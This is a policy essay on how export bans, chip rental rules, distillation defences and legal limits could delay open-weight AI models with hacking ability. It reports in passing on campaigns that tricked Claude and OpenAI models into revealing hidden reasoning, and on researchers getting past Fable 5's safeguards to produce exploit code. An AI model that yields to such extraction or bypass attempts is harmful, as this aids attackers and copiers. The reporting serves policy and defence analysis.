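An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job. If a closed model first becomes good enough in January and open models trail by six months, attackers can expect a good enough open model in July, however much better closed models are by then.

### From a server to a single computer

The strongest open models need servers, so it takes longer still for the same ability to fit on one person's machine. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old.

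Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it needs about 160 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. That is too much for a gaming card but only about a ninth of what Kimi K3 needs. In *a year to fix security*, a programmer who writes as jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run it day and night, so attackers can automate their work with very little human help.

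The price of using a given level of AI ability also falls quickly, by a factor of 13 a year according to a September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. Open models can cut the price further. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, both solved some hacking tasks every time. On those tasks, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro.

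A well-funded criminal group can rent servers, so it can use a large model as soon as the weights are published. A lone hobbyist may have to wait until a model with the same ability can run on a gaming computer. A ban on publishing large models would delay the criminal group, but it might not delay the hobbyist if developers could still publish small models that were just as capable.

### What one country's ban would add

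When a country stops its own developers from publishing, people who want an open model turn to the best one from somewhere else. The ban therefore delays access by:

lag of the best developer still publishing − lag of the best developer before the ban

Epoch's scores from spring 2026 give a rough idea of the delay. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on April 20, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so the best Chinese open models trailed closed models by about five months. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used here to represent US open models, scored 140.8. OpenAI's closed o1 had passed that level in December 2024, so US open models trailed by 16 months when Kimi K2.6 came out. We can also suppose that the best developer in any other country trails by 18 months.

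| Who stops publishing | Best remaining source | Wait after a closed model reaches the level | Delay from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | China | 5 months | None |
| United States only | China | 5 months | None |
| China only | United States | 16 months | 11 months |
| United States and China | Another country | 18 months | 13 months |

The zero for an American ban is the firmest number in the table. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models, and the results hardly changed for any date after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. For about two years, removing every American open model would have made little difference to how far open models trailed closed ones. An American ban would have an effect only if American developers were about to publish a better open model than Chinese developers had.

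The 16-month lag reflects what American companies have chosen to publish. They could release stronger open models, since their closed models are ahead of China's. If China stopped publishing and the United States did not, an American company might release a much stronger model to win over users of Chinese models. Newer American open models may also have shortened the lag already. Epoch's list included Google's Gemma 4 without a score and predates Amazon's Ergo. Nvidia and Meta publish weights too. The 11 months in the third row is therefore probably an overestimate.

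The last row depends on an invented number, the 18 months by which France's Mistral is assumed to trail. If it trailed by ten, a joint ban would add only five months of delay. Few other developers could quickly replace the Chinese and American companies, since only two of the 24 on Lambert and Brand's list are from outside those countries. Some projects elsewhere also start from Chinese weights, as Rio de Janeiro's did, and a joint ban would leave them with old weights to build on. But people would keep every model already published, including Kimi K3, so even a ban that everyone joined would delay access only to abilities that no open model had yet.

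### Whether China would join

Chinese companies supply nearly all the up-to-date open language models, as Graham Webster wrote in Transpacifica, so the length of any delay depends mostly on the Chinese government. During 2026 it moved from discussing limits privately to publishing a draft.

In May, Chinese legal experts proposed a three-tier system. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China. The Commerce Ministry then met with AI companies, Reuters reported in July. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials discussed limits on both closed and open models, and one source told Reuters that they also discussed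 making leaks of AI technology a national-security offence.

On July 17, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. For that reason, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights. He thinks the government wants both openness and secure, controllable AI, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

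Webster gives several reasons why Beijing had allowed open releases until then. The releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract investors and staff, and suited companies with too few chips to serve many users themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, since the state already watches the internet closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change it.

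The October 16 draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and describes the use of important data as a separate ground for restriction. Kimi K3, with 2.78 trillion parameters, would exceed the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

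The draft has large exceptions for open models. It would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. But companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, while the list was still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and suggests that Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license.

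Six days later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open release and overseas use, according to *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (The Business Times, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. Comments on the draft closed on November 15.

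Chinese companies have already become more cautious. In November, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, that Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft export ban would also cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. A month earlier, the security firm CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

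In July, Webster suggested watching for two signs of a government clampdown: companies no longer releasing their best models openly, and open models with government-required limits. Something like both has now happened, but neither is conclusive. Alibaba had begun keeping its top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. Ding and Anderson describe the reductions in hacking ability as following signals from the government, but don't report an order.

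China therefore looks more likely to remove particular abilities from its open models, or hold back a few of its best models, than to end open releases. It could do either without an agreement with the United States. If Chinese developers weakened their models' hacking skills for their own reasons, attackers everywhere would wait longer for an open model with those skills. The delay would be shorter if someone could cheaply fine-tune the skills back in.

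### What defenders could do with the time

The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. If an open model with the same ability arrives after five months, as in the table's first two rows, about 590 flaws (1,000 × 0.9^5) will be left for it to find. If a joint ban delays it for 18 months, about 150 will be left. If defenders fix nothing, attackers will find all 1,000 on either date.

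Mozilla has shown how much defenders can do with early access to a model. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that its staff had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts 423 security fixes in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that August, so Mozilla had a head start of about four months. That head start came from the usual gap between closed and open models and from Anthropic's choice of early users, without any restriction on open weights.

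Fixing a flaw in Firefox doesn't protect users until they receive the update. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can study the fix and work out the flaw before then. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Closed models can do it too. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a test in which Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. A longer delay before the next open model wouldn't help much, because each new fix reveals a new flaw. Anthropic recommends getting updates to users faster.

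Mozilla is also an unusually capable defender. It has its own security staff, worked directly with Anthropic, and can update most users' browsers over the internet. A hospital with old equipment or a volunteer who maintains a small program may have none of these advantages. The American programmes that gave defenders early access, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, reached companies, foundations and governments, and jyn thinks they did a lot of good. But finding flaws in other people's software doesn't guarantee that the flaws will be fixed. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3. It let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but published the weights two weeks later. Volunteers would have struggled to fix that many flaws and get the updates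 to every user in that time.

Two weeks can be enough for a first round of testing, like the one AISI and CAISI carried out on Kimi K3. A thorough test would take longer, especially if testers had to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harm. A required delay of a month or two could give them enough time, but defenders would need much longer to repair old software.

Biological defences take longer. A company that makes DNA to order can check each request against the genes of known pathogens, but a customer it refuses can try another supplier. Nearly every supplier therefore has to screen requests, and many governments would have to require this and inspect for it. A delay of five or six months would help only if most of that work were already under way. Even the 13 months in the joint-ban example would be a short time to pass laws in several countries, and Amodei fears that vaccines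 and treatments could take years.

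## Controls on chips, hosts and buyers

A government can't recall a model's weights once they are published, but it can make later models harder to train, host or sell. By early December 2026 the United States had restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and American developers had made their closed models harder to copy. Measures against hosts and buyers were more limited.

### The November 2026 chip rule

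The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could no longer freely buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported the chips, and engineers in China used them over the internet. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop such remote use when it involves a large amount of computing.

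The rule binds anyone who exports the chips or later passes them on, in any country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They need a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Access by companies from Macau and 21 other places under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, counts towards the same limit, as does access by foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

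To rate a chip, the department multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With newer hardware, a data centre would cross the threshold at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or five of its 72-chip GB200 racks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is a small cluster for training an advanced model. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would do about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26, the figure in China's own draft export rule. They could still train a smaller model or run existing ones.

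A company that supplies chips to a data centre must obtain the data centre's checks on who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the department will presume that the seller knew of the restricted use. Installed chips can also need a licence if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

A Chinese company might try to stay below the threshold by renting 600 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. Some of those deals would still require a licence under a 2023 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the department now reads the rule as requiring one when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing, so each data centre would need at least 1,200 H100s in total to avoid this requirement. The ten sites would also be a poor substitute for a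 single large one, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, which is slow between distant buildings. If the operators networked the sites to work as one, the department would add their capacity together.

Other routes are harder to close. The rule covers computing power that a Chinese company gets through an intermediary, but a shell company with well-hidden owners might pass a data centre's checks. National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have never left the country. A Chinese developer could therefore rent a large cluster in Texas more easily than in Malaysia, unless another rule or the cloud company's own policy prevented it.

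To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to American-owned buyers are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Another provision makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips designed by Chinese companies.

The department may not have the legal power to do all this. It used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed that power from Congress.

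### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two Chinese developers faced delays (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). Some of the delays had already happened and others were forecasts, and its sources gave two different causes.

| Reported delay | Status in late November | Cause given |
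|---|---|---|
| Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 | Had happened | Partly, better defences against distillation |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Forecast | The chip rule |
| Moonshot's development slows | Had happened | Better defences against distillation |
| Moonshot's gap between major releases grows from 6 months to 12 or more | Forecast, if it loses all overseas computing | The chip rule |

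All four rows rely on sources Reuters did not name, and most rely on a single person. Neither company commented. The timing does support the split between the causes. The rule was only a week old, and some data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so the rule can hardly have been the main reason GLM-5.5 missed November.

Moonshot's doubled interval is a worst case. The company was looking for more computing in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. But it had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries named in the rule. These two reports are better evidence that the rule was having an effect, because they describe what companies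 had done rather than what they expected.

In the worst case, the time between a developer's releases would double from six months to twelve, and the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Even then, the wait for open models would grow by only three months on average, and six at most, if each new model is as close to the best closed ones as before. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would arrive around the middle of 2027.

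Other developers could fill part of the gap. In the same week as the report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters instead of waiting for the 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA (2026) that blocking distillation and limiting chips affect different stages of training. Developers use distilled data mostly in the later stages, when they refine a model for particular tasks, so blocking distillation slows the smaller updates first. Chip limits matter more for pretraining, which takes most of the computing behind a flagship model. If he is right, the larger effect of the November rule would not appear until 2027.

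### Distillation and access to closed models

The companies that sell closed models can restrict what other developers learn from them. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models through false accounts, against their terms of service. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the company attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five of them:

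| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's rate. The totals don't show who was collecting fastest because they cover different periods.

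The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a developer can use it to teach another model more than the answers alone would. Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' reasoning, and both say the campaigns tried to trick the models into revealing it. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and kept copies for training.

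OpenAI made its own allegation on September 30, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said it had found about 16,000 requests, from more than 4,000 users, that followed a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the effort but was not sure that a single group had run all of it. OpenAI also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

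Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

No outsider has checked the account records behind these claims, and both accusers would gain from restrictions on their Chinese rivals. But in early July, independent researchers showed that the method worked by recovering hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The same attacks failed after the researchers warned the companies. These results make the allegations more believable but don't show who carried out the campaigns.

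The evidence that distillation produced Kimi K3 in particular is weaker. The busiest days of the campaign OpenAI describes were July 24 and 25, more than a week after Moonshot announced the model. The White House alleged that Moonshot had copied Fable 5, but in September Anthropic identified Z.ai as the developer that tried to copy Fable. Nearly all the Moonshot requests in the one ten-day sample Anthropic described went to the older Opus models. Even if Moonshot is telling the truth about its architecture, it could also have used distilled data, since a better design and better training data both improve a model.

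Banning individual accounts did little at first because others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic has since started giving users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text and has made it harder to carry protected reasoning from one account to another. It also uses a program to screen requests for extraction attempts, and may require customers who seem suspicious to prove their identity. On October 12 the company said that distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% less reasoning as a result of these measures, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

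That range is Anthropic's own estimate. If exchanges had fallen by the same proportion, a 90% cut in Alibaba's 151 million would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic had attributed to three companies together in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic says distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a 90% cut might not be enough.

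The defences also affect ordinary customers, though Anthropic says its screening blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. Since September 24 it has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones, to make repeated attempts expensive. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques (Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*).

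A distiller can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic watched Z.ai's staff give up on copying Fable's hacking skills and turn to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The Information then reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. However, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has published technical evidence for this. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta. So one company's defences will mostly protect that company, and only similar defences at all the leading developers would slow open models much.

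American open-weight releases would complicate this further. Anyone who has a model's weights can generate as much of its reasoning as their computing power allows, and the developer has no account to close. Chinese developers could train their models on the output of a strong American open model, though one well behind the best closed models would be less useful for this.

Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that chip limits and defences against distillation reinforce each other. A developer short of chips has more reason to distil, but it also needs chips to train on what it collects. The delays Reuters reported fit that argument but don't show how much each measure would achieve alone.

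### Hosts and bans on named models

According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, The New York Times reported in July that the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese open models instead of all of them. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Such lobbying would be in tension with OpenAI's signature on the open-weights letter and with Amodei's public statement that he has never sought a ban.

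A ban on a named model would work mainly through companies that run models for others. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and they would almost certainly obey an order to drop one. Banning models by name would do less damage than a general ban, because a hospital could keep using a harmless Chinese model while the government barred one that had failed a test.

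Keeping the list up to date would be harder. Officials would have to deal with renamed and fine-tuned copies and keep up with Chinese companies, which publish new models every month. If reviews were slow, officials would often ban a model that its users were about to replace.

No broad ban seems to have taken effect by early December, when Chinese models still processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter, an American service.

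Download sites have mostly acted in response to private pressure, such as the copyright notice sent to GitHub and the pressure from payment companies on Civitai. Neither reason applies when Moonshot or Alibaba publishes its own model and lets everyone copy it. Hugging Face lets publishers require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading a model. This can create a record of who downloaded the file, but one approved user can give it to everyone else, as the LLaMA leak showed.

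### Government buyers and the Entity List

Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Like regulators in Italy and South Korea, they worried mainly about the app sending data to China. A government that distrusts the weights themselves needs a wider rule that covers every product built on them.

Such a rule would bind suppliers who want government contracts. But a supplier may not know which model is inside software it buys from someone else, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen doesn't have to keep the name. The government would need to require disclosure all the way down the supply chain. A procurement ban can protect government systems from hidden faults in a Chinese model, but it doesn't stop criminals from using one.

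American suppliers need a licence, which is hard to get, to sell controlled goods to a company on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a committee of several American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but that the Trump administration had still not listed them in June 2026 because it wanted to avoid trouble with Beijing.

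Adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology. It would not make it illegal for Americans to download DeepSeek's models, because the list restricts what people send to a company, not what they receive from it. A listing may also do little to stop a company from publishing strong models. The department listed Z.ai, under the name Zhipu, in January 2025, and the company went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open models of 2026, though it might have done even better with free access to American chips.

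### Location checks and shut-offs in chips

Some lawmakers want the chips themselves to help with enforcement. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method relies on the speed of light:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
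3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer unless someone has extracted its key.

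Location checks would help against smuggling but not against renting. A chip in a Malaysian data centre passes the test whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing, which is why the November rule calls for records about customers instead. An owner could also disconnect a smuggled chip from the internet. The seller would then know from the missing replies that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

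A shut-off would be more powerful. The chip could stop working unless its maker or a government regularly sent it a new signed permission, so a smuggled chip would eventually become useless. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against this in August 2025, comparing it to the Clipper chip and warning that hackers and hostile states would try to take over any built-in switch. A thief with the signing key might be able to keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker might shut down hospitals or banks by blocking the permissions. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can turn off. A few days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain whether one of its chips had such a feature, which Nvidia denied.

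Reber's objection is much stronger against a shut-off than against a location check, which can't disable anything. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate where its chips are. The harder problem for both is that the many chips already in data centres have no such feature that a government could enforce, and people will be using them for years.

### Whether chip limits speed up China's own chips

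Critics of chip controls argue that a Chinese developer that can't rely on Nvidia will buy from Huawei, whose chips will then improve faster. They say the United States would get a few years of delay and then lose its influence. Brokat's success with German banks in the 1990s is a reason to take this argument seriously, but writing encryption software was far easier than making advanced chips.

Chinese developers are moving towards domestic hardware. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Alibaba's cloud unit said its own chips could run the model, and that engineers had adapted a Huawei system to run it too. But running a finished model is much less demanding than training one, and Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train Kimi K3.

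China is still short of computing power for training. Reuters' source on Moonshot said that China didn't have enough to replace what the company might lose abroad. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough for training. He expected the effect to vary by company, because Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. The November rule may therefore shift the lead among Chinese developers towards those already working with Huawei.

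The United States has also both loosened and tightened its controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China and began judging each case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A seller may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to users in the United States. Ten months later, the department restricted the rental of similar chips abroad. Because of these changes, developers in China can't tell how much American hardware they will be able to get in two years, and that uncertainty alone is a reason to invest in Huawei.

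Lifting the limits would not necessarily keep China dependent. Its government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and Chinese companies would have reason to build one even if Nvidia could sell to them freely. The controls have probably sped up the shift, but nobody can say by how many years. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term and Chinese developers to become less vulnerable later. He would judge progress by the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 the critical year for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

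A shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights. Tighter chip limits could therefore result in fewer or weaker Chinese models but make their developers more willing to publish the weights, which supporters of the limits don't want.

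## What the law allows and already requires

American export law covers chips much more easily than published weights. The Commerce Department could write its November chip rule because an advanced chip is a controlled item wherever it goes. The same regulations generally don't apply to a file that anyone can download. The First Amendment may also protect publishing weights, though no court seems to have ruled on the question.

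### Why published files fall outside the export rules

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to control commercial goods, software and technical knowledge that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Cremean explains in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that the bureau keeps a list of controlled items, each with a category number. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it. She found that the bureau's few controls on AI software covered only specialised closed models.

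Both kinds of control apply only to items that are "subject to" the regulations, and section 734.7 excludes most published software and technology. Software counts as published once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on, for example on a website that anyone can visit. An American programmer can therefore post an ordinary program online without an export licence, even though people in Iran may download it. Weights under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence fit the definition of published software well. Amazon's Ergo is a less certain case because its licence restricts resale by larger companies. Meta's first LLaMA model would have fitted the definition poorly, because Meta gave it only to researchers it had approved.

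The department wrote this exclusion itself and has made exceptions to it. Since 2020, people have needed a licence to post certain files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Weights are also files that a machine can use directly, so the department could try to write a similar exception for them, but it would have to defend that exception in court.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

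President Joe Biden's administration added model weights to the export control list in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials feared that copies stored abroad would be stolen or passed on to hostile governments. Exporters would need a licence for every country, and the bureau would refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send weights to most places without applying for a licence. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, according to the law firm King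 & Spalding.

The rule exempted open-weight models, however much computing had gone into them. The bureau said this was because the best open models were still weaker than the best closed ones, and the benefits of letting people publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, instead attributes the exemption to the difficulty of enforcing a control after publication. The difference matters because the bureau's reasoning could support a control on publishing open models if they caught up with closed ones or became more dangerous.

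Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even above 10^26 operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Guarding a closed model would have achieved little when anyone could download a better one. But the exemption also let a foreign developer narrow the American control by publishing a strong model. If the rule had been in effect when Moonshot released Kimi K3, every closed American model weaker than it would have become exempt.

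Companies never had to comply, because two days before the deadline of May 15, 2025, the bureau announced that it was abandoning the rule. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster reports that Category 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 chip rule removed it. The November rule describes its predecessor as having "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

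Category 4E091's threshold of 10^26 training operations would have missed many of the models it was meant for, regardless of how dangerous they were. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

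A fixed threshold misses more as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would two years later take:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

A government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would also cover weaker models whose developers had used the same amount of computing power less efficiently. Testing what a model can do avoids this problem, but it is slower than counting operations, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

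### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

When the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The government did not use category 4E091, although the category was still in the regulations. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

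Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected security partners. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone.

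Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model the company tested could also write the demonstration attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in getting the order lifted. But if the results were right, the order removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

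The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to nearly every foreigner. It also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

It was also unclear whether using a model on someone else's servers counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights. The government could reply that people can use the answers to copy the model through distillation. The Harvard essay points out that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though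 a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distillation therefore seems a weak reason to treat access as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, such as certain hacking software. This argument would support limits on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover remote use.

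The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, when Anthropic was already negotiating with the government. On June 26 the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited number of trusted users, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. On June 30 the department withdrew the order with the legal questions still open, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious ways around those safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research. The order lasted only 18 days, but it gave officials considerable influence over how Anthropic released its models.

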